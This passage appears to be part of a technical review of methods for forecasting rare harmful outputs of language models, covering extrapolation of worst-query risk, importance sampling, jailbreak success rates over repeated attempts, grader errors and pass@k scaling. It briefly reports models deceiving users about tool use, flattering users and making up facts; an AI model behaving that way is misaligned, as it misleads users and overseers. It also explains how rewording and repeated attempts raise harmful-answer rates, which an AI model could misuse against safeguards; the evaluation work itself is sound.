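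The line was more accurate in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk for misuse were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single such forecast therefore has a considerable chance of a very large error.

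Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, probably because a larger test reaches further into the tail. The baseline's average error hardly changed.

The gap between the methods is widest for behaviour frequency because the worst p rises slowly with n. In the example above, increasing the prompts a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, raises the worst p only about thirtyfold. A method that slightly underestimates high values of p will therefore greatly underestimate how many prompts exceed a given threshold.

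The very small errors for misaligned choices partly reflect an easier task. A model choosing between two options often picks the misaligned one with high probability under at least some of the system prompts, which leaves little to forecast. When no test prompt had reached a 50% probability of the misaligned choice, the error for worst-query risk rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

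A smaller test also defined p as the share of sampled answers that contained a key piece of harmful information, whatever the wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries per topic. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for simply taking the highest p in the test set. When the highest p was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. That figure does not measure false alarms, which would require cases where the highest p stayed below 50% in deployment.

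The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the test sets, whereas a forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion covers six. Each further factor of ten assumes that the line stays straight over a range where nobody has checked it, though Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extension on the logarithmic plot. In the example, the forecast for a billion prompts would put the worst-query risk at 45%, and the available evidence doesn't show how far off that figure might be.

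### When the line is too high or too low

In the misuse experiment, the line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, while the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time and by larger amounts. Jones and colleagues assume an unbiased method would underestimate 50% of the time, so by that standard the line is cautious. It is more cautious than that comparison suggests, because a perfect estimate of Q(n) would fall below the actual worst-query risk 63% of the time.

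Schwarzer and Niekum traced part of this caution to the third step of the method. They infer from Jones and colleagues' published graph that the method plots the highest of m scores at S = 1/(m + 1), the average share of prompts that score at least as high. But the line uses log S, and the average of log S differs from the log of the average S. On the logarithmic scale, the top prompt out of 1,000 is on average about a one-in-1,800 prompt, but the method plots it as one in 1,000. The tenth-highest score needs a correction of only 5%, so the line climbs too steeply and, on average, ends too high. A different formula for S can remove this bias, but not the random scatter.

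Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error on real users' prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven Qwen and Gemma models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of 2,050 other prompts, although the deployment was only about eight times larger than the test.

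The line can underestimate scores because the tail curves upwards, so that scores rise faster than the line as prompts become rarer, or because the deployment contains a kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare scores from the test alone.

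They propose to change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where small Qwen models had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version of the training on the WildChat prompts reduced the squared error 3.2-fold.

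However, a more predictable model is not necessarily safer. In the password game, training without a safeguard against raising the risk reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but increased the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and training requires deployment-sized sets of prompts, so the approach is unproven for large commercial models.

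### Measuring p with fewer attempts

These forecasts all start from an estimate of p for each test prompt. When the outcome is one exact sentence, an evaluator can calculate p in a single pass by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive token. But a model can convey the same harmful information in many other sentences, and this product doesn't include their probabilities.

A count of harmful answers in a random sample includes every wording, but it takes many attempts. At p = 10^−4, 100,000 attempts produce ten harmful answers on average, and the estimate still has a relative standard error of about 32%. Doing this for 1,000 prompts would take 100 million attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing that number by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten with the highest p.

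Angell and colleagues, in work for ICML 2026, use importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They sample answers from a variant of the model in which harmful behaviour is commoner, and then correct for the difference between the two models. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to the prompt, and V(x) the probability that the variant does. Let h(x) be 1 if the grader judges x harmful and 0 otherwise. For k answers x_1 to x_k from the variant, the estimate is

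p ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · P(x_i) / V(x_i)

Each harmful answer x from the variant counts as P(x)/V(x) of a success, where P(x) and V(x) are the probabilities that the original and the variant give x. If the variant is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give x, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a success. The estimate is right on average because V(x) multiplied by P(x)/V(x) is P(x). This requires the variant to have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original could give.

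Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 10^−4 and the variant does so half the time. In 500 attempts, the original model would probably give no harmful answers, while the variant would give about 250. If all 250 had the same weight, the standard error would be 4.5% of p. Ordinary sampling would need about five million attempts to match that, 10,000 times as many.

Angell and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold saving. In practice, the variant and the original tend to give different harmful answers, so the weights vary widely and a few large ones can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose a variant that would keep this variation small. Pushing a variant further towards harmful behaviour yields more harmful answers but makes it less like the original.

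A poor match can produce an underestimate that looks precise. Suppose 90% of the original model's harmful answers are of a kind that the variant gives only once in 100,000 attempts. In the example with p = 10^−4, 99.5% of samples of 500 would contain no answer of this kind, and their estimates would be about ten times too low. In the other 0.5%, a single such answer would make the estimate about 180 times too high. The estimates would therefore be correct on average, even though almost every one would mislead the evaluator.

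Angell and colleagues checked their importance-sampling estimates, which used 1,000 answers per request, against the results of sampling 10,000 answers per request from the original models. The estimates generally agreed with those results. The method also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts at least as well as ordinary sampling did, and its advantage was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

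Angell and colleagues say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about 10^−4. At that probability, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time they contain none. Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. The check is therefore much stronger for p = 0.01 than for p = 10^−4, and it cannot confirm the values far below 10^−6 that they list for some requests.

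Importance sampling is mainly a tool for developers and for users of open-weight models, because Angell and colleagues' way of building the variant requires access to the model's parameters.

### Other routes to very small probabilities

An evaluator can also estimate p by blending the original model with a variant that shows the behaviour more often. At each token, the software mixes the two models' scores for the next token in a chosen proportion. The evaluator measures the rate of harmful outputs at several proportions where they are frequent enough to count, then extrapolates to the original model alone. For example, if the rate is 30% when the original model has 50% of the weight, 3% at 70% and 0.3% at 90%, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.1% at 100%.

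With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logarithm of the harmful rate fell roughly in a straight line wherever the rate was below 50%. The test used requests that the model had refused in all of 100 attempts. The extrapolation distinguished requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many attempts, and better than importance sampling. However, this tests ranking, and a method can rank requests well while getting their rates wrong. The straight line was observed in only one pair of models and has no theory behind it. The extrapolation can also miss kinds of harmful answer that the variant seldom gives.

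*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples without a variant. According to Angell and colleagues, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a modification of the one before, to steer sampling towards answers that score highly on some measure. The demonstration used a tiny story-writing model and a readability score, so it does not show how well the method would work for harmful answers. Many of the extreme outputs were highly repetitive texts that no person would write but to which the model gave a high probability.

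*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare events among a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Activations vary continuously, so the search can move gradually towards a rare output, which is hard to do with text because it changes only in whole tokens. The paper presents its estimates for individual events as a complement to Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which they might make more precise.

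### From measured prompts to unseen ones

Angell and colleagues also tested whether their estimates could predict the risk from prompts they had not measured. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none designed to get around the safety training. Ordinary rewording had large effects. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, p rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

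They split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, used 30% as the test set, and predicted the worst-query risk for the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with p at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if five of about 2,300 test paraphrases had p above 50%, a deployment of 1,000 prompts would have an 88% chance of containing at least one such prompt. The predictions matched the results well at several thresholds.

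This is a fairly easy test. If the split was by paraphrase, as the description implies, nearly all 309 requests had versions in both sets, so the unseen prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the forecast required little extrapolation. If an evaluator takes F directly from the test results, the formula gives zero for any τ above the highest p in the test set. Predicting larger values still requires an assumption about the tail, such as Jones and colleagues' line.

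### Predicted and observed rates in ChatGPT

The experiments so far compare forecasts with held-out test prompts, but OpenAI has also compared them with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grader then counted how many new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share showing each kind is the forecast, which OpenAI can check by repeating the measurement on real traffic after release.

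The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases in retrospect.

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it may seem, because some types of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every release, so even a forecast of no change could correlate strongly with the observed rates.

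For GPT-5.4, the simulation was little better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer than the previous rate in 8 of 11 such categories. Among changes of this size in disallowed content, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the set of deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for its standard safety reports.

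The worst error was for a behavior in which the model used the browser tool as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulated software environment and the real one. When they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, which removes any change in what users ask, most of the largest errors remained. A rare-event forecast would have the same problem if its estimates of p came from an environment unlike the one users have.

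The simulation also works to some extent without private data. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.4. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts.

These results concern average rates of misbehaviour common enough to count, so they do not test Jones and colleagues' line. The lowest rate at which Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000, which is also the zero-failure bound for 100,000 trials. They state that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million; the chance of seeing it even once would be about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the imbalance, which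 is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of answers.

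## What makes these forecasts wrong

A forecast for 100,000 attempts depends heavily on the prompts that never succeeded in the test. Some of them may be very hard and others impossible.

### Prompts that can never succeed

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 100 prompts, and no attempt succeeds on 40 of them. If those 40 prompts all have p = 0, pass@100,000 is about 60%. If they all have p = 10^−4, it is almost 100%. The evaluator could easily see the same data in both cases, because even at p = 10^−4 there is a 67% chance that all 4,000 attempts at those prompts fail.

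A Beta distribution spreads its probability between 0 and 1 and puts none of it at exactly zero. Under a Beta fit every prompt therefore succeeds eventually, and the forecast climbs towards 100% whatever the data. To allow for impossible requests, Feng and colleagues add a parameter π, the share of requests with p exactly zero. For large k their formula becomes

ASR@k ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − k^(−α) · Γ(α + β)/Γ(β))

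which levels off at 1 − π. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a study of how to divide a budget between producing answers and checking them, offers the same option. Iyengar also uses a fit that assumes no particular shape for the distribution and can put any share of it at zero.

Such a fit estimates π mainly from the prompts that succeeded only a few times. Under Beta(0.3, 5.3), about 40 prompts in 100 would have no success in 100 attempts, 12 exactly one and 7 exactly two. If that many prompts succeeded only once or twice, the 40 with no success are plausibly the hard end of a continuous range, and the Beta forecast of 95% at 100,000 attempts is reasonable. If instead nearly all of the other 60 succeeded often, the 40 look like a separate group, and the fit puts π near 40% and the forecast near 60%.

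But the prompts in a separate group may be very hard rather than impossible. If the 40 prompts all have p = 10^−4, the counts show the same gap, and the fit with π forecasts 60% when the true rate is almost 100%. So a plain Beta fit forecasts too high a rate when some prompts are impossible, but adding π can make the forecast too low when those prompts are only very hard.

A run of failures can be misleading. Iyengar counts 44 of the 128 MATH problems as ones that Llama 3 8B almost never solves. But in Brown and colleagues' records, the model gave the right final answer at least once within 10,000 attempts on all but two of the 128. It could therefore solve at least 42 of the 44, if solving a problem only requires the right final answer.

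The best reason to include π is independent evidence that a prompt is impossible, such as a wrong answer key. For harmful requests, Feng and colleagues suggest that safety filters and hard refusals could make p = 0. A filter that blocks every answer to a request is much better evidence for p = 0 than a hundred refusals.

Otherwise the evaluator can make more attempts at the failing prompts. If the 40 prompts still have no success after 750 attempts each, their average p is below 10^−4 with 95% confidence. However, if they all had p = 10^−5, there would still be a 74% chance of seeing no success in those attempts, and pass@100,000 would be about 85%. An honest forecast for 100,000 attempts would give the results with and without the assumption that some prompts are impossible, even if the results differ widely.

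### Graders that make mistakes

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives examples of graders that err in both directions. Unit tests can miss unusual cases and so accept a faulty program, while automatic graders for mathematics often recognise only some of the valid answers. If a grader accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f, the single-attempt probability it measures is

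τp + f(1 − p)

With f = 10^−4, an impossible prompt has a 63% chance of appearing solved after 10,000 attempts. If the 40 failing prompts in the example are impossible, the measured pass rate would be about 85% at 10,000 attempts and almost 100% at 100,000. A perfect grader and p = 10^−4 would produce the same counts, so no statistical method could tell the two explanations apart without someone reading the answers.

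When a grader rejects right answers, it usually distorts a forecast of task success less than when it accepts wrong ones. A grader that rejects half of the right answers halves the measured chance of success per attempt, so reaching the same measured success rate takes twice as many attempts. If the share of unsolved prompts falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.3, this raises that share by only 23% at a given number of attempts. The exception is when a grader rejects every right answer to a prompt, because the prompt then looks impossible to solve.

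An answer that the grader misses can be more serious when measuring harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways graders do not detect. If a grader never recognises a certain kind of harm, the measured rate of that harm stays at zero however many attempts are made.

The rarer the outcome, the more of the accepted answers are mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about mathematics, derives this from Bayes' theorem. For a grader that accepts every right answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

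(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

A grader that works well in an ordinary test can be almost useless for measuring rare events. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on p, the fraction of the model's answers that are correct. That share is about 1% when p is 50%, about half when p is 1%, and about 99% when p is 0.01%.

False positives are fairly easy to correct, because people need to read only the answers that the grader accepted. In 10,000 attempts at each of 40 impossible prompts, a grader with f = 10^−4 would accept about 40 of the 400,000 answers. Finding harmful answers that the grader missed takes much more work, since they are among all the answers it rejected. Proving in advance that a grader is good enough also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that f is below 10^−4, people would have to check by hand that about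 30,000 answers are wrong, and the grader would have to accept none of them.

The effect of a grader's false positives on pass@k also depends on how they are spread across prompts. If they all fall on one prompt in a hundred, they can raise pass@k by at most one percentage point, but the same number spread evenly could make every prompt look solved with enough samples.

In their accuracy tests, Kazdan et al. and Feng et al. each used one grader for both the small sample and the full record, so the tests do not measure grading errors. A forecast can predict the grader's verdicts very well and still be wrong about how many answers were actually correct or harmful.

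### Producing a right answer and picking it out

Pass@k does not measure whether a user could pick out the right answer. On MATH, the automatic selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried barely improved between 100 and 10,000 attempts, even as pass@k approached 100%.

Iyengar derives a formula for the chance of submitting a right answer. Suppose the grader checks k attempts and the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the grader accepts none. If s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the grader accepts an attempt, the chance that the submitted answer is right is

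(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The first factor is the grader's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts anything. Extra attempts increase only the second factor, so the result can never exceed the precision. Suppose a model has p = 5% on a problem, and the grader accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones:

| Attempts (k) | At least one right answer | The submitted answer is right |
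|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 51% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 51% |

This ceiling is hard to detect in a test with few attempts. Iyengar proves that over k attempts, false positives lower the success rate by at most k times their average rate, f. If f is 0.1%, they lower the success rate by at most one percentage point at ten attempts, but they can lower it by far more at a thousand.

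Many systems submit the answer the grader scores highest. With many attempts, success then depends on the grader's precision among its very highest scores, which may be better or worse than its average precision.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already measured the ceiling on programming problems. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, as the imperfect grader, then ran the much larger test sets in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to find out which accepted programs really worked. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem.

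In one study, programs that passed the ordinary tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even the programs that passed were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model cannot catch up with GPT-4o by making more attempts checked by the same tests. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that weaker models can reach through repeated sampling.

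Stroebl and colleagues also calculated when to stop sampling if a right program is worth 1 and a wrong one that passes is worth −C. Continuing makes sense only while a newly accepted program has more than a C/(1 + C) chance of being right, which is 80% for C = 4. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be faulty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts cost nothing, and it was zero for some weak models and high values of C.

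In Iyengar's October 2026 results on three sets of programming problems, wrong answers from stronger models passed the tests more often than wrong answers from weaker models, perhaps because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This is compatible with the earlier finding because stronger models also give fewer wrong answers. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, about 3% of its accepted answers are wrong. If a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, about 19% of its accepted answers are wrong.

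Adding graders does not always help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language-model graders. Suppose each grader accepts right answers 90% of the time, a particular third of wrong answers 80% of the time, and the other wrong answers never. One grader then accepts 27% of wrong answers, while the majority of a very large panel accepts 33%. The panel also accepts every right answer, but if half of all answers are right, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 75%, compared with 77% for the single grader. A majority vote lowers precision when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Real graders met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

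Adding tests can fail in a similar way. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies coding tasks that contain a false premise, using model-written tests to select one of 64 candidate programs. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by only about 2.6 points on MBPP. The paper attributes this to contaminated tests. Presumably, a model that accepts a false premise also writes tests based on it.

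A forecaster can allow for selection by measuring the grader's error rates on a small set of answers whose correctness is known. Iyengar's method does this, usually with 8 to 64 attempts per task. It predicted the success of submitted answers clearly better than a fitted power law for software-engineering agents, and modestly better for programming problems with real tests. It had no advantage in predicting pass@k, or in predicting success when the system submitted the highest-scoring answer.

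Someone who wants a harmful answer may face the same selection problem, depending on the harm. They can easily recognise a refusal, and if the text itself causes the harm, as with abuse, they don't need to choose among the harmful answers. The problem arises when they need accurate information but cannot tell which answers are accurate. If only 20% of the harmful answers are accurate, their chance of acting on an accurate one stays at 20% after any number of attempts.

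An expert, or anyone who can test answers easily and safely, is much better than other users at telling which answers are correct. ASR@k is therefore closer to the real risk for skilled users than for unskilled ones. It also depends on how the harm grader defines a harmful answer. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key piece of information, which does not show that the rest of the answer was correct.

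### Attempts that depend on one another

The pass@k formula doesn't apply to agents that learn from their failures or users who rewrite a prompt after a refusal, because p, the chance of success on a single attempt, then changes between attempts. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance of success within ten attempts is 43%. The formula with p fixed at 1% gives 9.6%.

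Dependence between attempts can also make the forecast too high. An agent that reads its own earlier work may stick to a wrong idea, so its tenth attempt is less likely to succeed than its first.

The formula can still hold when the prompt changes between attempts. Feng and colleagues count the whole process as one attempt: an attack method writes a version of the request, the model answers and the grader judges the answer. As long as each version is drawn at random without regard to earlier results, the attempts remain independent, and p is the average over all versions.

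An evaluator can handle learning the same way, by counting an entire session as one attempt, letting the agent or user adapt freely within it, and starting each new session from scratch. The formula then predicts success over many sessions. In the Erdős tests, for example, an agent could work on a conjecture for up to 72 hours in a single attempt. But sessions are expensive, so the evaluator will usually have few of them. The forecast also still excludes anything a person learns in one session and uses in the next.

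Attempts can be independent even when a model's answers vary little. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, p is close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, so extra attempts add little. A fitted difficulty distribution accounts for this, but only at the temperature the evaluator used to collect the data.

Attempts become dependent when they share a random event, such as an outage that makes a whole batch fail. A forecaster would then wrongly count that one event as many separate failures.

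Forecasts that combine several models can be wrong if they assume the models fail independently. If two models each fail on 40% of prompts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only 16% of prompts, but if they fail on the same prompts, both will fail on 40%. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. A second model helps when it does better than the first on the problems that the first still fails. Likewise, a user who takes a refused request to another model gains most if the two models refuse different requests. An evaluator can measure how much the models' failures or refusals overlap only by testing both models on the same prompts.

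### Different prompts, models and limits

Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted α and β are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack method, model and grader, so changing any of these can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate their forecasts remain when real prompts differ in kind from the test prompts. They hope that past usage will often resemble future usage, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it as its abilities grow. A small trial release would supply realistic prompts, but only from the time of the trial.

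Even ordinary rewording can invalidate a forecast for a single prompt. For one request that Angell and colleagues paraphrased 25 times, Llama-3.1-8B had a p of 1.4 × 10^−7 with the original wording and 1.4 × 10^−3 with the riskiest paraphrase. Trying the original wording a thousand times would give about a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer. Trying each of the 25 paraphrases 40 times, also a thousand attempts, would give at least a 5% chance, even without learning anything from the refusals.

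These figures come from importance sampling, and values as small as 10^−7 are hard to check. The riskiest of 25 paraphrases raises p more than a typical rewording does, and some rewordings lower it. But a person making repeated attempts needs only one wording that works, so tests of persistent misuse should include several wordings of each request and treat them as a single prompt whose wording is chosen at random.

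A harmful test set can also overstate the risk from ordinary traffic, because most real prompts are harmless. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to this case by counting k prompts as about k · h attempts, where h is the share of traffic that attempts one harmful request. If h is one in 10,000, a million prompts contain about a hundred attempts. The developer needs to know h, which may rise if word spreads that an attack works.

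A forecast also applies only to the model version tested. If an update halves a small p on every prompt, the curve keeps its shape, but reaching the same rate takes twice as many attempts. If an update introduces a new kind of failure, the old data provide no evidence about it. The obvious remedy is to repeat the measurements after each update. Jones and colleagues also suggest forecasting continuously during deployment, which keeps the prompts current and lets evaluators correct the forecast with new evidence.

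Finally, real users may not be able to make k attempts. A rate limit of 100 requests a day only spreads a thousand attempts over ten days, but a ban can stop them altogether. If each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q, the chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + q − pq)

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%. Without bans, a user who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If each failure carries a 1% chance of a ban, the user has only a 9% chance of success, even with unlimited attempts. With the same ban risk and a p of 10%, the chance is 92%. Bans therefore protect best against requests the model already refuses almost every time.

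Bans protect less if banned users can return. Ten accounts would raise the 9% to about 61%. Bans offer no protection for open-weight models, because users can run them on their own computers. Bans also do little to reduce aggregate risk when the harmful answers come from many people who each ask once.

### Whether real risk is higher or lower than forecast

There are good reasons to think these forecasts overstate real risk. Testers can repeat a request 10,000 times when no real user would try it more than a few times, and the grader may count answers that would not help anyone do harm. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high when they used them to choose between two models for writing test prompts, and that the overestimate grew as they forecast further ahead.

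The contrary view is that these tests understate what a determined attacker can do. Angell and colleagues used fixed wordings and single requests in their 10,000-attempt test, whereas a determined person can rephrase, hold a long conversation and switch models. Angell and colleagues also point out that attack methods that now try each prompt only once could work with fewer prompts if they repeated each one. Most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low even in their own controlled test, where the attacker did not adapt.

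ASR@10,000 is probably far too high for an unskilled person on a monitored service, who cannot check the answers and may lose the account. It is more likely to be too low for an expert with an open-weight model and time to adapt. A developer forecasting misuse therefore has to specify how many attempts the user can make, whether they can adapt between attempts, and whether they can recognise a correct answer.

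## Use in forecasting what models can do

All the forecasts so far concern a model that an evaluator can already sample. Developers and governments also want to know what a larger model will do, or what the same model will do after more training.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested three such laws for pass@k in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They used the Pythia family of models, which comes in eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with versions of each saved at different points in training. The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

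All three laws predict −log(pass@k), with constants fitted separately for each k, but they take different inputs:

| Input | Formula for −log(pass@k) |
|---|---|
| Training compute, C | E + A / C^α |
| Parameters, N, and training tokens, D | E + F / N^β + G / D^γ |
| Average probability, g, that the model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions | E + K · (−log g)^κ |

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × N × D. In each law, −ln(pass@k) cannot fall below E however many resources are added, so pass@k can never exceed e^(−E).

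To test the laws, Schaeffer and colleagues hid the results of the model trained with the most compute (12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens) and predicted them from models trained with less. On GSM8K, the compute law's forecasts for k = 1 and k = 100 became reliable once the fit included models with about a hundredth of the hidden model's compute. The error in −log(pass@k) levelled off at around 10%. For k = 10,000, the fit had to include models with about a thirtieth of the hidden model's compute, and the error levelled off below 100%.

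A 10% error in the logarithm would turn a true pass rate of 2% into a forecast as low as 1.4% or as high as 3.0%. The larger error at k = 10,000 may matter less than it seems. If the true rate is 95%, its negative logarithm is 0.05, so even a 100% error would give a forecast of 90% or 100%.

The compute law changes shape with k, the number of attempts. On GSM8K, its floor falls from about 2 at one attempt to almost zero by a hundred, and its exponent α rises from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.38 at 10,000. Ten times more compute therefore shrinks the part above the floor by 24% at one attempt and by 58% at 10,000. The simpler, steeper curve at larger k did not make the hidden model easier to predict from much smaller ones.

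The floor describes the Pythia models and their training data, not a limit on language models in general. On MATH, the floor was still about 0.45 at 10,000 attempts, which would cap pass@10,000 at 64%, but the smaller Llama in Brown and colleagues' tests solved nearly all of its MATH problems with that many attempts.

The law based on reference solutions had the most stable constants, but its predictions were no more accurate overall than those of the other laws. On GSM8K, the constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 1/100,000 of the hidden model's compute. On MATH, one of them was stable only down to about 1/100. Using this law also requires g for the model being predicted, so a developer who has not yet trained that model must forecast g first.

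The compute law assumes that developers divide compute well between parameters and tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it follows from the second law if N and D are always the best choice for a given C, in which case

α = βγ / (β + γ)

Many developers train a smaller model on more tokens because it is cheaper to run. If β and γ are both 0.3, a model with a tenth of the best number of parameters for its compute performs like an optimally sized model with 23% of that compute. To allow for this, a forecaster needs to know N and D, not just C.

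These results support forecasts over a 30- to 100-fold increase in compute, within one family of models and on school and competition mathematics. They rest on a single hidden model, and no Pythia model had the further training that developers now use to improve reasoning.

### How many attempts training needs

Much of that further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

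If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, it needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The exact numbers are 299 attempts at p = 1% and 2,995 at p = 0.1%. This is the same calculation as for a clean safety test, solved for the number of attempts instead of p.

Training runs usually make far fewer attempts at each problem. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used batches of 128 problems with eight attempts at each. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the 1,024 attempts in a batch would produce about one success on average, with a 36% chance of none. Eight attempts at a single problem would produce at least one success about one time in 13 if the chance per attempt were 1%, and about one time in 125 if it were 0.1%.

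Before training begins, the average pass@8 over the training problems is the share of them expected to produce at least one success in a group of eight attempts. A developer can use it to choose the group size or to leave the hardest problems until later. The estimate soon goes out of date, because success on easier problems can raise the model's chance of solving harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems with no successful attempts need some outside structure before the model can learn anything from rewards.

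### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

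An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 on half the problems and p = 0.01 on the other half, and training changes these values to 0.9 and 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. But the untrained model solves more problems with eight or more attempts, and at 256 attempts it solves 96% of them, compared with 51% for the trained model.

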